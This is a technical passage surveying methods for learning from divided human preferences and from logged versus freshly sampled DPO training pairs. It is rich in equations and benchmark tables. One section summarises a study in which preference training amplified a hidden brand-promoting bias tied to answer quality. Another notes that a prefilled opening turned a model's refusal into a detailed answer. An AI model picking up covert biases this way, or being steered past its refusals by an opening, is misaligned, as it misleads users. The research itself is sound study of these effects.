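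A third option helps because of the shape of the logistic curve. Near zero, $\sigma(z) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{4} - \frac{z^3}{48} + \dots$, which has no $z^2$ term. Pair votes therefore depend on the average gap and the average cubed gap, but not on the average squared gap, which measures how strongly people are split. With three responses, if one leads the other two by $z$, its share is $\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2z}{9} + \frac{z^2}{27} + \dots$, which has a $z^2$ term. If each person's rewards for their first, second and third choices are 1, 0 and −1, about 24% of people in population I pick B from the three and 38% pick each of the others, while in population II about 24% pick A and 38% pick each of the others.

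For three or more options, Chidambaram and colleagues restate a theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in econometrics in 2012. One choice per person identifies $G$, given unlimited people and three conditions:

- Extreme weights are rare enough, as they are in most common distributions.
- The features of the responses vary in every direction, over a range that includes zero.
- The responses people see don't depend on their preferences.

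The second condition fails if the logging policy never varies some feature, and the third fails in PRISM's later turns, where participants judge the model they liked best.

Many pairs from one person are also enough to find $b_u$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that someone prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ equal $b_u\cdot(\psi(x,y_1)-\psi(x,y_2))$, so enough sufficiently different pairs give a system of equations with one solution for $b_u$. This takes at least $d$ pairs, so a reward built on an embedding of 4,096 numbers requires at least 4,096 different pairs from each person, each repeated enough to estimate its odds. Rankings of three or more responses are necessary only when each person's judgments are few and unlinked, although Raheja and Pochhi omit this condition when they summarize the result.

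The theorem also assumes that everyone makes logistic errors. If that is wrong, a third option can't replace repeating questions and allowing abstentions, which Saravanan and colleagues recommend.

### Finding groups with EM-DPO

To use such data, Chidambaram and colleagues propose EM-DPO, which applies the same expectation-maximization approach as MaxMin-RLHF directly to policies. It trains $K$ of them at once, one for each supposed type of person. In each round, it first estimates the probability that person $u$ belongs to type $k$ from how well policy $k$ predicts that person's choices:

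$$q_{uk} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j \text{ of } u)}{\sum_{l} \eta_l \prod_j P_l(\text{choice } j \text{ of } u)},$$

where $\eta_k$ is the estimated share of type $k$. Then it retrains each policy with DPO, weighting each person's choices by $q_{uk}$. For example, suppose there are two equally common types, and someone makes three choices to which the first type's policy gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and the second type's 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The first choice alone puts the person in the first type with 80% probability, and all three together with 93%.

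The main test used simulated people, each with one of three personalities, who chose the phrase that suited them best. Two of the personalities had exactly opposite weights, as in the proof above, and each person made only one choice. The table shows how often the trained policies ordered new pairs correctly.

| Training | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
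| One policy | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, pairs | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate policies, known personalities | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Adding a third option improved accuracy for the two opposed personalities, as the theorem predicts, but accuracy stayed far below what is possible with known labels. Some of the gain may come from a choice among three options carrying more information than a choice between two.

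In a second test, 1,500 simulated people from four countries answered 32 survey questions each. EM-DPO was more accurate than a single policy for Britain (71.0% against 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% against 75.4%), and slightly less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico. In both tests, the evaluation matched each group with whichever trained policy worked best for it. A real system would have to make that match using a new user's own choices.

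### A distribution of rewards for each response

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed alongside their Borda count result, does not try to identify groups. It replaces the single reward for a response with a distribution, so that a response everyone finds acceptable can look different from one that people love or hate. In the simplest version, the model outputs a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$ for each response to a prompt, and predicts that

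$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu(y_1)-\mu(y_2)}{\sqrt{s(y_1)^2+s(y_2)^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the predicted probability of each recorded choice. A second version outputs a probability for each of several fixed reward levels.

Ordinary anonymous pairs are enough to fit the model, which estimates $s$ from results that are closer to even than a single reward would predict. Suppose a response has a mean of 1 and faces two opponents with means of 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the response's own standard deviation $s$ is 0.5, it beats the weaker opponent 92% of the time and the stronger one 8% of the time. If $s$ is 2, the figures are 69% and 31%. If the log contains only the weaker opponent, the 69% could equally come from a response with a mean of about 0.34 and a standard deviation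 of 0.5. The estimate of $s$ therefore depends on which opponents the logging policy supplied.

For populations I and II, the method learns nothing about disagreement, because equal means fit the even votes whatever the standard deviations are. It also treats the rewards of two responses as independent, so it can't represent that the people who like A are the ones who dislike C. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* shows that anonymous votes can't identify the average reward, so $\mu$ isn't a reliable estimate of it.

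The practical use of these models is to treat divisive responses cautiously. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained them on the combined HH-RLHF data and scored each response by a low percentile of its distribution instead of the mean. On the jailbreak test described earlier, the version with fixed reward levels then scored the harmful response higher in 13.4% of pairs, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. The new models did no better than the ordinary one when they used the mean, so the gain came from the cautious scoring rule. This rule suits safety, but it would also reject a response that a minority needs and others dislike. The method needs no information from a new user, and it gives every user the same responses.

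### Shared prototypes with personal weights

PAL, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025, does learn about individuals, by assuming that their tastes are mixtures of a few common ones. It maps each response to a point $f(x,y)$ and learns $K$ prototype points $p_1,\dots,p_K$. Each person has an ideal point, which is a weighted average of the prototypes, and prefers responses closer to it:

$$r(x,y,u) = -\Big\| f(x,y) - \sum_{k=1}^K \omega_{uk}\,p_k \Big\|^2, \qquad \omega_{uk}\ge 0,\quad \sum_k \omega_{uk} = 1.$$

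Training fits $f$, the prototypes and everyone's weights together, using a logistic loss on the recorded choices. In another version, the prototypes depend on the prompt, so the model can represent someone who wants short answers to factual questions and long ones to personal questions.

Suppose length is the only feature and the two prototypes are 50 and 200 words. Someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has an ideal length of 95 words and prefers an 80-word answer to a 200-word one. For a new user, PAL keeps the prototypes fixed and estimates only the weights. If the user chooses 80 words over 200, their ideal is probably below 140 words, the midpoint between the two answers, which would put the weight on the shorter prototype above 0.4. With two prototypes, a few such choices can give a good estimate of the user's weights, but these prototypes can't represent someone who wants 300 words, because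 that length is outside their range.

PAL needs a log that shows which judgments came from the same person. On a dataset of Reddit summaries, Chen and colleagues reported that PAL was 1.7% more accurate than the previous best method for people in the training data and 36% more accurate for new people, with a hundredth of the parameters. The large gain for new people fits PAL's design, which leaves little to learn about each new person.

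### A latent variable inferred from a user's choices

Variational Preference Learning, which Poddar and colleagues introduced in 2024, drops the assumption of fixed prototypes. It has two networks. An encoder reads a set $C_u$ of one person's past comparisons and outputs a normal distribution $q(z\mid C_u)$ over a hidden list of numbers $z$, which stands for that person's tastes. A reward model then scores a response given $z$. Training minimises

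$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(\cdot\mid C_u)}\Big[\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)} \log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z)-r(x,y_l,z)\big)\Big] + c\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid C_u)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big),$$

where the sum is over that person's comparisons. The first term rewards a $z$ that predicts the person's choices. The second, with strength $c$, keeps $z$ close to a standard normal distribution unless the choices justify moving it.

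The encoder estimates $z$ for a new user from a handful of their comparisons, without further training. A policy trained with $z$ as an extra input can then use that estimate to tailor its responses to the user. The training data must link several comparisons to each person, or the encoder has nothing to infer $z$ from.

To test their method on language models, Poddar and colleagues built simulated users from UltraFeedback, whose responses have separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. Each type of user cared about one of these qualities, and the tests included versions with two and four types. The method predicted choices more accurately than an ordinary reward model or distributional preference learning, neither of which takes into account who is choosing. But these users consistently applied one clear criterion, so their preferences are easier to infer from a few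 choices than those of real people.

### Variation in preference strength

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, model a narrower kind of difference, in how consistently people choose the response with the higher reward. Write $\Delta_\theta$ for the policy's log-probability ratio to the reference on the winning response, minus the same ratio on the losing response. DPO multiplies this by a fixed $\beta$, but MixDPO draws $\beta$ from a distribution $p$ and learns $p$ together with the policy:

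$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MixDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim p}\,\sigma(\beta\,\Delta_\theta)\Big].$$

One version uses a log-normal distribution for $\beta$ and approximates the inner average with 16 random draws. The other uses a gamma distribution, for which the average has an exact formula. Both versions need only anonymous pairs, and new users don't have to supply any data because everyone still gets the same policy.

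Both distributions allow only positive values of $\beta$, so everyone in the model prefers the same response, some more consistently than others. MixDPO therefore can't represent two groups with opposite preferences, and for populations I and II it would learn that all three responses are equally good. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, not disagreement about what quality is.

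MixDPO's loss can even reduce a minority's influence. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.02 or 0.18 with equal probability, and a recorded choice contradicts what the policy has learned, with $\Delta_\theta = -40$. The gradient of the loss with respect to $\Delta_\theta$ has size 0.098 under DPO with $\beta = 0.1$, but only 0.014 under MixDPO, which attributes the choice almost entirely to the low value of $\beta$, as if the person had barely cared. The smaller gradient helps if the label is a mistake, but it discards information if the person belongs to a group that disagrees with the majority.

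The main results for Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, are win rates against the same model before preference training, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge.

| Training data | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRISM | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| Community Alignment | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| HH-RLHF | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |

Imai and colleagues say that MixDPO reduces to a fixed strength when people's preferences are similar, as they believe is the case in HH-RLHF. If so, the gamma version should have matched DPO there, but it did 11 points worse, and 17 points worse with Llama-3.2-1B. DPO used $\beta = 0.1$ throughout, while MixDPO could change both the average $\beta$ and its spread, so some of the gains may come from a better average.

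The MixDPO paper also proposes using the learned variance of $\beta$ to measure how much preferences vary in a dataset. The variance fell quickly on HH-RLHF and more slowly on PRISM and Community Alignment. But *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that in a related method, which also fits a scale to preferences, differences in response length can change the fitted scale even when people's preference strengths are the same. MixDPO's variance may have a similar problem, because $\Delta_\theta$ sums over tokens and longer responses can produce larger values.

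### Pooling similar users

When each person has made only a modest number of judgments, fitting a separate reward for each one gives noisy results. Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, address this with an algorithm called Off-C2PL. It uses the same linear reward $b_u\cdot\psi(x,y)$ as the identification theorem and assumes that people fall into clusters with identical weights, though it knows neither the clusters nor their number. Its steps are:

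1. Fit an estimate $\hat b_u$ to each person's own judgments.
2. Measure what those judgments cover. Write $\delta_i$ for the difference in features between the two responses in comparison $i$. The matrix $M_u = \sum_i \delta_i\delta_i^\top$, plus a small constant on the diagonal, records how much information the data has in each direction. Its smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}(M_u)$ belongs to the least-covered direction.
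3. Give $\hat b_u$ a margin of error $R_u$, which shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}(M_u)}$.
4. Link two people if $\|\hat b_u - \hat b_v\| < t - \alpha(R_u + R_v)$, where $t$ is a threshold that the team picks and $\alpha \ge 1$ adds caution.
5. Pool the target user's data with that of everyone directly linked to them, and refit.
6. Choose the policy with the highest estimated reward after subtracting a penalty for uncertainty.

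Liu and colleagues prove that, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the shortfall from the user's best policy is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\big(1 + t\sqrt{N_{\mathrm{diff}}}\big)}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}},$$

where $N_{\mathrm{diff}}$ is the number of pooled judgments from people whose weights actually differ from the user's, and $\lambda_{\min}$ now refers to the pooled data. Raising $t$ brings in more data, which reduces noise, but also more people with different tastes, which adds bias. If the log covers all directions well, the bound is proportional to $\sqrt{1/N} + t\sqrt{\rho}$, where $N$ is the number of pooled judgments and $\rho$ the share that come from people with different weights. With 100 judgments per person and $t = 0.1$, the terms are as follows.

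| Data used | Noise | Bias | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user's own | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| Plus 9 people with the same tastes | 0.032 | 0 | 0.032 |
| Plus 10 more with different tastes | 0.022 | 0.071 | 0.093 |

Adding the last ten people nearly cancels the benefit of adding the first nine. If the team knows a lower bound on the distance between clusters, it can remove the bias by setting $t$ no higher than that bound, but it will then find fewer matches.

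Liu and colleagues tested Off-C2PL on synthetic data and Reddit summaries. They report that its shortfall from the best policy was 61% smaller than that of k-means, a standard clustering method, and 80% smaller than that of a method based on DBSCAN, another clustering algorithm. The advantage was clearest when each person had few samples.

A log that underrepresents some preferences causes problems at several steps. Suppose responses differ in length or tone, and 99 of a user's 100 comparisons vary only the length. If each comparison changes one feature by one unit, the information is 99 for length and 1 for tone, and the bound depends on the smaller number. The margin of error can then be large enough to make the right side of the condition in step 4 negative, so the algorithm links this user to no one, not even people with identical tastes. New users have the same problem until their judgments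 cover every direction, so they must supply more judgments than PAL or Variational Preference Learning would require. The penalty in step 6 also steers the policy away from kinds of response that are rare in the log, which may be the ones a minority prefers.

To remedy this, Liu and colleagues propose asking the user more questions, each time choosing the pair whose difference $\delta$ has the largest $\sqrt{\delta^\top M^{-1}\delta}$, where $M$ is the pooled information matrix. If pooling has raised the information to 990 for length and 10 for tone, this value is 0.03 for a one-unit difference in length and 0.32 for a one-unit difference in tone, so the algorithm asks about tone. After starting with 20% of the data and asking 500 questions, it improved on the same method with randomly chosen questions by 58%.

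### Responses that no one has judged

Separating people solves one problem with logged data. In the earlier example with short, medium and long answers, the answer that the single reward ranked highest depended on the mix of pairs in the log. A method that correctly identifies the two groups will rank the answers correctly for each group under either mix. If it finds too few groups, it merges people again, and its rankings can again depend on the mix. Distributional preference learning and MixDPO don't link judgments by person, so their results can still depend on the mix.

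These methods cannot distinguish users who differ only in how they would judge responses missing from the log. In the earlier log of career advice, model A never asked about savings. Suppose two users both prefer encouragement to warnings, but one would love to be asked about savings and the other would hate it. Their logged choices can be identical, in which case every method here would treat them as the same person. In a linear reward, the weight on asking questions never affects a logged comparison, so a penalty on large weights sets it to zero. The learned reward then predicts that neither user cares about being asked.

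Reward models that fit the same choices can disagree about answers longer than any in the log. Suppose someone prefers 80 words to 40 and 120 words to 80, and the log contains nothing longer. A reward that rises steadily with length predicts that this person would prefer 500 words to 120. A PAL-style model with an ideal point at 150 words fits the same choices but predicts the opposite. More judgments of short answers may not show which prediction is right, and neither would a better estimate of who the person is. Variational Preference Learning could infer a user's $z$ with near certainty even if the log contains no evidence about how people with that $z$ react to long answers.

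Pooling can help when one user hasn't seen a kind of response but similar people have. This is also extrapolation, since it assumes that people who agree about some responses will agree about others. A team can test that assumption by hiding some users' judgments of one kind of response, predicting them from other people's judgments, and checking the predictions. PRISM's opening turns suit this test better than its later ones, for the same reason that they suit comparisons between groups.

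Coverage also has to be good enough for each group separately. Raheja and Pochhi measure it by the average of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{log}}(y\mid x)$ over responses from a policy $\pi$. A higher number means worse coverage. If the majority's favourite response makes up 50% of the log and a minority's makes up 1%, a policy that always gives the majority's favourite scores 2, while one that always gives the minority's scores 100. If the minority's favourite never appears, the ratio is infinite, and the team has to collect judgments of new responses before it can confidently train a policy for that group.

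## Choosing which model's responses to train on

If a team collects new judgments to add to its log, it may have two kinds of pairs for the same prompts. Logged pairs contain responses from other models or from people, and fresh pairs contain responses sampled from the model being trained. The DPO loss doesn't depend on who wrote a response, but training on logged pairs can still produce a very different model than training on fresh pairs, even when the same judge labels both.

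### How a pair moves probability

DPO lowers its loss by widening the gap between $s_\theta(y_w)$ and $s_\theta(y_l)$, where $s_\theta(y)$ is $\beta$ times the change in a response's log-probability since the reference policy. For one pair, the derivatives are

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)} = \beta\,\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_l) - s_\theta(y_w)\big).$$

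Training therefore pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down with equal force. This force starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the gap between the two log-probabilities widens.

Equal pushes on the chosen and rejected responses change their log-probabilities by different amounts. A log-probability can fall without limit but can't rise above zero, and it changes faster when a token is unlikely. If a model chooses between two tokens and gives one of them probability $q$, a small step on that token changes its log-probability in proportion to $(1-q)^2$, which is 81 times larger at $q = 0.1$ than at $q = 0.9$. A rejected response therefore falls faster as it becomes less likely, and a chosen response rises more slowly as it becomes more likely.

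Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, derive a similar asymmetry for raw probabilities. The DPO loss's derivative with respect to the rejected response's probability is $\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)/\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$ times as large in magnitude as that for the chosen response's, and this ratio grows as training succeeds. They argue that DPO gradually stops raising the probability of chosen responses and mainly lowers that of rejected ones.

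The loss can even fall while both responses become less likely. Suppose both start with a log-probability of −100, and training lowers the chosen response to −110 and the rejected one to −140. At $\beta = 0.1$ the scaled gap is 3, and the loss has dropped from 0.69 to 0.05. But the chosen response is now about 22,000 times less likely, and the gradient weight on the pair is less than a tenth of what it was, so further training on the pair does little to make the chosen response more likely again. Yan and colleagues attribute such joint declines to shared wording. Two answers to the same prompt have many tokens in common, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the probability of the other.

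Probabilities sum to one, so any combined probability that the chosen and rejected responses lose goes to other responses, including ones that nobody judged. This can happen even if the chosen response becomes more likely. Suppose a policy gives the chosen response 2%, the rejected response 40%, and responses absent from the data 58%, and that each response has its own score, as in a lookup table. If training raises the chosen response's score by 1 and lowers the rejected one's by 1, the new probabilities are 7%, 19% and 74%. The absent responses gain 16 percentage points, while the chosen one gains 5.

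*What Matters in Data for DPO?* contains a theorem that a high-reward response keeps its probability if it is absent from the data. The example shows that this can't be true in general. In a lookup table, the odds between any two absent responses do stay constant, so a good one doesn't become more likely relative to a bad one. In a neural network, those odds can change too, because responses share parameters, but no judgment in the data determines the direction of the change.

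The effect grows as the model that generated the responses differs more from the model being trained. A rejected response from the trained model itself starts out fairly likely, and suppressing it takes many steps. A rejected response from another model may consist of tokens to which the trained model already assigns low probability. Those probabilities fall quickly, so the loss is already low before the probability of the chosen response has risen much.

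Yan and colleagues illustrated this with a small network that chose among ten responses to each of four prompts. They gave responses a starting probability of 0.12 to imitate fresh data and 0.02 to imitate logged data. When chosen and rejected responses both started at 0.12, the best response reached a probability of about 0.6, and little probability went to responses outside the data. The experiment exaggerates the effect because the network trained on the same pairs for hundreds of passes, whereas a language model typically sees each pair about once.

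Fitting a separate reward model to the same pairs avoids this problem, because rewards don't have to sum to one. But the mix of pairs can still affect the ranking when people disagree.

### Conflicting results on mathematics and chat

To test real models, Yan and colleagues trained two versions of Baichuan2 on mathematics problems. For the fresh pairs, the model wrote eight solutions to each problem and GPT-4 picked the best and the worst. In the logged pairs, the chosen response was the dataset's own solution and the rejected one came from Qwen1.5-7B, a weaker model. The table shows the share of test answers that GPT-4 gave full marks.

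| Chosen response | Rejected response | 13B model | 33B model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No preference training | No preference training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Fresh | Fresh | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Logged | Fresh | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Fresh | Logged | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Logged | Logged | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Training on fully logged pairs lowered the smaller model's score by more than 5 points but raised the larger model's by 2. The comparison also changes more than the source of the responses. GPT-4 both selected the fresh pairs and graded the test, so models trained on those pairs had learned from the choices of the model that graded them.

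*InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared training a model on its own responses with training it on responses from Qwen2.5-72B, a much stronger model. In both cases, the same reward model, ArmoRM, picked the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. Mistral-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned to imitate example answers but had little other post-training, did significantly better with Qwen's responses than with its own. Models with more extensive instruction tuning did slightly worse with Qwen's responses. These results are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, which has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with answers from a version of GPT-4 Turbo.

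| Model | Before DPO | Qwen's responses | Its own responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.6% | 46.9% | 48.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 47.9% | 65.8% | 68.4% |

The logged pairs improved these models by 18 to 24 points, but fresh pairs helped slightly more. The choice of outside model mattered more than whether the pairs were logged or fresh. Gemma reached only 57.2% with responses from Athene-70B instead of Qwen.

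A larger set of experiments also suggests that the better choice depends on how the logged responses compare in quality with the model's own. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) trained 225 models with each of four methods, including DPO. On Magpie-Air, whose responses came from a stronger model than those being trained, most methods did best with the logged responses. On UltraFeedback, whose responses were worse than the starting models' own, most did best with responses sampled from the starting model.

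The best choice also depended on the KL penalty. With their own method, fresh responses worked better at $\beta = 0.1$, but the strong logged responses gave the best results overall at $\beta = 0.003$. This makes sense because a policy that must stay close to its starting point gains less from information about responses it rarely gives.

Some evidence doesn't fit this account. In *CroCo* (2026), the multilingual model EuroLLM-9B gained at most 1.7 points over its baseline from DPO on another model's responses, and often nothing. With its own responses, it came out ahead in 10 of 14 settings. The paper attributes the difference to the source of the responses rather than their quality. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the Magpie-Air results.

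### The stage of training

*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* suggests that models need different data at different times. It trained three models for two rounds on every combination of fresh pairs and logged UltraFeedback pairs, all labelled by the preference model PairRM. The results are again length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
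| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Logged | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Fresh | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Logged | Logged | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Logged | Fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Fresh | Logged | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Fresh | Fresh | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama-3, which was already instruction-tuned, always gained more from fresh pairs. Zephyr, which had received only imitation training, did best when trained on logged pairs first and then fresh pairs, and scored 11 points lower with the order reversed. Phi-2 did slightly better with logged pairs throughout, but its scores hardly changed.

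The paper's explanation is that a model first needs varied responses to learn what the judge prefers, and later needs high-quality ones. To test this, the paper trained Zephyr on responses from Llama-3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the Llama-3 responses raised Zephyr's score by 5.4 points, about as much as its own responses did and far less than UltraFeedback's 12.7. After a round of training on UltraFeedback, the Llama-3 responses added 8.6 points and more UltraFeedback pairs added only 3.0, but Zephyr's own responses added the most, 12.5.

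The paper also offers a test to run before training. For each prompt, a team takes two fresh and two logged responses and has the preference model compare each fresh one with each logged one. If the logged responses win most comparisons, the team should train on them, and otherwise on fresh ones. Fresh responses won 62% of the time for Llama-3, 40% for Zephyr and 23% for Phi-2, so the test picked the better option for each model's first round of training. (The paper's formula describes these figures as the logged responses' share of wins, but its decision rule only works if they are the fresh responses' share.) The test failed for Zephyr after a round of training on fresh pairs, when fresh responses won 58% of the time but training on logged pairs helped more. The paper attributes this to the lower quality of the fresh responses, which had a length-controlled win rate of 46% against the logged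 ones in a separate comparison.

When the population is divided, this test needs a separate result for each group. Suppose 70% of people prefer the fresh response 80% of the time, and the other 30% prefer the logged one 90% of the time. Fresh responses win 59% of all comparisons, so the pooled test would discard the logged responses, which the smaller group strongly prefers.

### Chosen and rejected responses

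The quality of the chosen response in a preference pair matters more than the quality of the rejected one. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* used the Skywork reward model to rank five responses to each UltraFeedback prompt, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different pairings. When the chosen response was always the best of the five, changing the rejected one moved the AlpacaEval 2 score only between 33.6% and 36.5%. When the rejected response was always the worst, improving the chosen one raised the score from 25.8% to 36.5%.

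Widening the quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses contributed little by itself, although a wide gap is often recommended. When *What Matters in Data for DPO?* kept the chosen responses the same and used worse rejected ones, scores rose by only 0.8 to 1.4 points.

The paper also paired the best logged responses with rejected responses from the current model. It proves that when $\beta$ is small, DPO on such pairs is close to plain imitation of the chosen responses. In the experiment, this kind of DPO raised the score from 12.7% to 37.6%, and plain imitation raised it to 35.8%. The same kind of pairing produced almost no improvement in the mathematics experiment. If DPO is mostly imitation in this case, a likely reason is that the reference solutions were less useful to imitate than the best chat answers.

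When a model learns by imitating the chosen responses, it matters who chose them. If each pair is decided by majority vote and the majority always prefers short answers, every chosen response will be short, and the model will learn to write only short ones. Improving the chosen responses by the majority's standard doesn't make them more useful to people with other preferences.

### Fresh sampling over several rounds

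The most direct remedy for off-policy pairs is to sample new responses after each update and have people judge them. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that methods that learn only from the starting model's responses need a number of comparisons at least proportional to $C/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $C$ measures how poorly those responses cover what the method has to learn about. Poor coverage can add exponentially more comparisons for these methods than for repeated fresh sampling.

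Suppose everyone likes a response that makes up 0.1% of the starting model's output, and each round of training multiplies its odds by ten. Its share rises to 1%, then 9%, then 50%, so after two rounds the team has plenty of examples to judge. If the team sampled only from the starting model, one sample in a thousand would be that response in every round.

When people disagree, the same process removes responses that a minority likes. If such a response starts at 10% and each round divides its odds by ten, a thousand fresh samples contain about 100 examples at first, 11 after one round and 1 after two. The team then has almost no new data that could show it was serving the minority badly. As Zhao and colleagues point out, fresh preference data is limited to what the model produces, and models tend to repeat themselves, so taking more samples may not bring back the missing kinds of response.

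### Mixing sources

A team can also combine logged and fresh responses. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* tested this by adding rejected responses from the model itself, so that 10% of the data was on-policy. This raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen responses were good, but by only 1.9 points when they were poor. Raising the on-policy share to 20% didn't improve on 10% in either case. With good chosen responses, the mixture lowered the score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, by about 2 points.

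Wang and colleagues mix the two sources within a single response. The stronger model writes the first two to eight tokens and the model in training writes the rest. ArmoRM then picks the best and worst of five such responses. Compared with training on entirely fresh responses, this raised Llama-3's score from 48.1% to 50.6% and Gemma's from 68.4% to 71.9%.

A few opening words can determine what kind of answer follows. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the model had refused to describe an event, but gave a detailed account after the opening "A few years ago". The outside model that supplies the opening therefore influences which kinds of response people compare, although it writes almost none of the text. Using openings from several models, or from people with different views, might add variety, but Wang and colleagues took them from one model at a time.

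### WPO

If a team has to use logged pairs, it can give more weight to those that resemble the current model's output. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2024, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the weights of its two responses. For a response of $n$ tokens, Wang and colleagues give the weight as

$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right),$$

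where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$ and the sum in the denominator runs over the whole vocabulary. The denominator is the average probability of a token that the model samples for itself. For example, if three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the denominator is 0.46, and the three ratios are 1.30, 0.65 and 0.22.

The model's own responses usually get weights above 0.9 and logged ones below 0.6. The two weights in a pair are multiplied, so a pair with two weights of 0.9 counts as 0.81 and a pair with two of 0.6 counts as 0.36. This reduces the influence of unfamiliar responses. Unlike the importance weights used to estimate a new model's performance from old logs, these weights don't use the logging policy's probabilities, so they don't correct for how often that policy produced each response.

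The results depend on the model. Wang and colleagues used WPO on a mixture of four fresh responses and one from Qwen for each prompt. Gemma scored higher than with ordinary DPO on fresh responses (72.3% compared with 68.4%), but Llama-3 scored lower (36.1% compared with 48.1%). On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, Llama-3 scored 16.4% after WPO, below its 21.2% before any preference training. Wang and colleagues suspect that Llama-3 lost earlier abilities.

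Reweighting also changes the mix of pairs, which affects the learned ranking when people disagree. In the earlier example, the population's preferences among short, medium and long answers put medium first if all pairs are equally common. If the current model rarely writes long answers, the weights might be 0.9 for short and medium answers and 0.4 for long ones. Each comparison between a short and a medium answer then counts 0.81 (0.9 × 0.9), and each of the others counts 0.36 (0.9 × 0.4), so short-medium comparisons make up 53% of the total weight. The ranking flips when their share passes 50%, so short answers now come first even though no judgment has changed.

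### Biases in a model's own responses

Fresh responses fit the model, but they also contain its biases. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studied models whose better answers also tended to contain an unrelated bias, such as promoting a brand. Judges preferred these answers for their quality, so the bias appeared mostly in the winning responses. The labels didn't record why a response had won, so training strengthened both the quality and the bias. Even reward models that didn't favor the bias on its own still selected for it, because it came with better answers. When biased and unbiased answers were equally good, the bias didn't grow.

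Hahm and colleagues then ran five rounds. In each, they added judgments of the latest model's responses, fitted a new reward model and retrained the original model. The bias rose about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and much less in the fifth. By the fifth round, nearly all the newly added responses were biased, so preferred and rejected responses often shared the bias and the new labels didn't favour it. But the quality of the responses also improved more slowly in that round. The researchers had deliberately trained their models to link bias with quality, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training.

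The same mechanism could favour one group's views even if people aren't choosing answers for those views. If a model writes most clearly when it takes one political position, people of all opinions may choose those answers for their clarity. A team can look for this by comparing how often people choose each position overall with how often they choose it when the competing answers are of similar quality.

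### Whose preferences improved

None of these results shows how more than one group's preferences fared:

- *3D-Properties* used GPT-4 to select fresh pairs and to grade answers.
- *InCo-DPO* and *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* both used ArmoRM to score training responses.
- *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* used PairRM, and states that disagreement between annotators is not its subject.
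- *What Matters in Data for DPO?* used Skywork.
- *CroCo* compared overall gains.
- *Alignment Tampering* used GPT-4.1 and checked its labels against a human survey, but the survey results are pooled.

Using one judge keeps the standard the same, which makes it easier to see the effect of changing the responses. It also removes disagreement from the data, so a higher score is not evidence that a model has become more pluralistic. For example, a model's average win rate could rise from 30% to 40% because it rose to 49% among 70% of users, even though it fell to 19% among the rest. A reward model that gives one score per response can't show this.

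A team can adapt the comparison test by having people from each group compare fresh responses with logged ones. With 200 independent comparisons per group, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

| Situation | Responses to train on | Reason or check |
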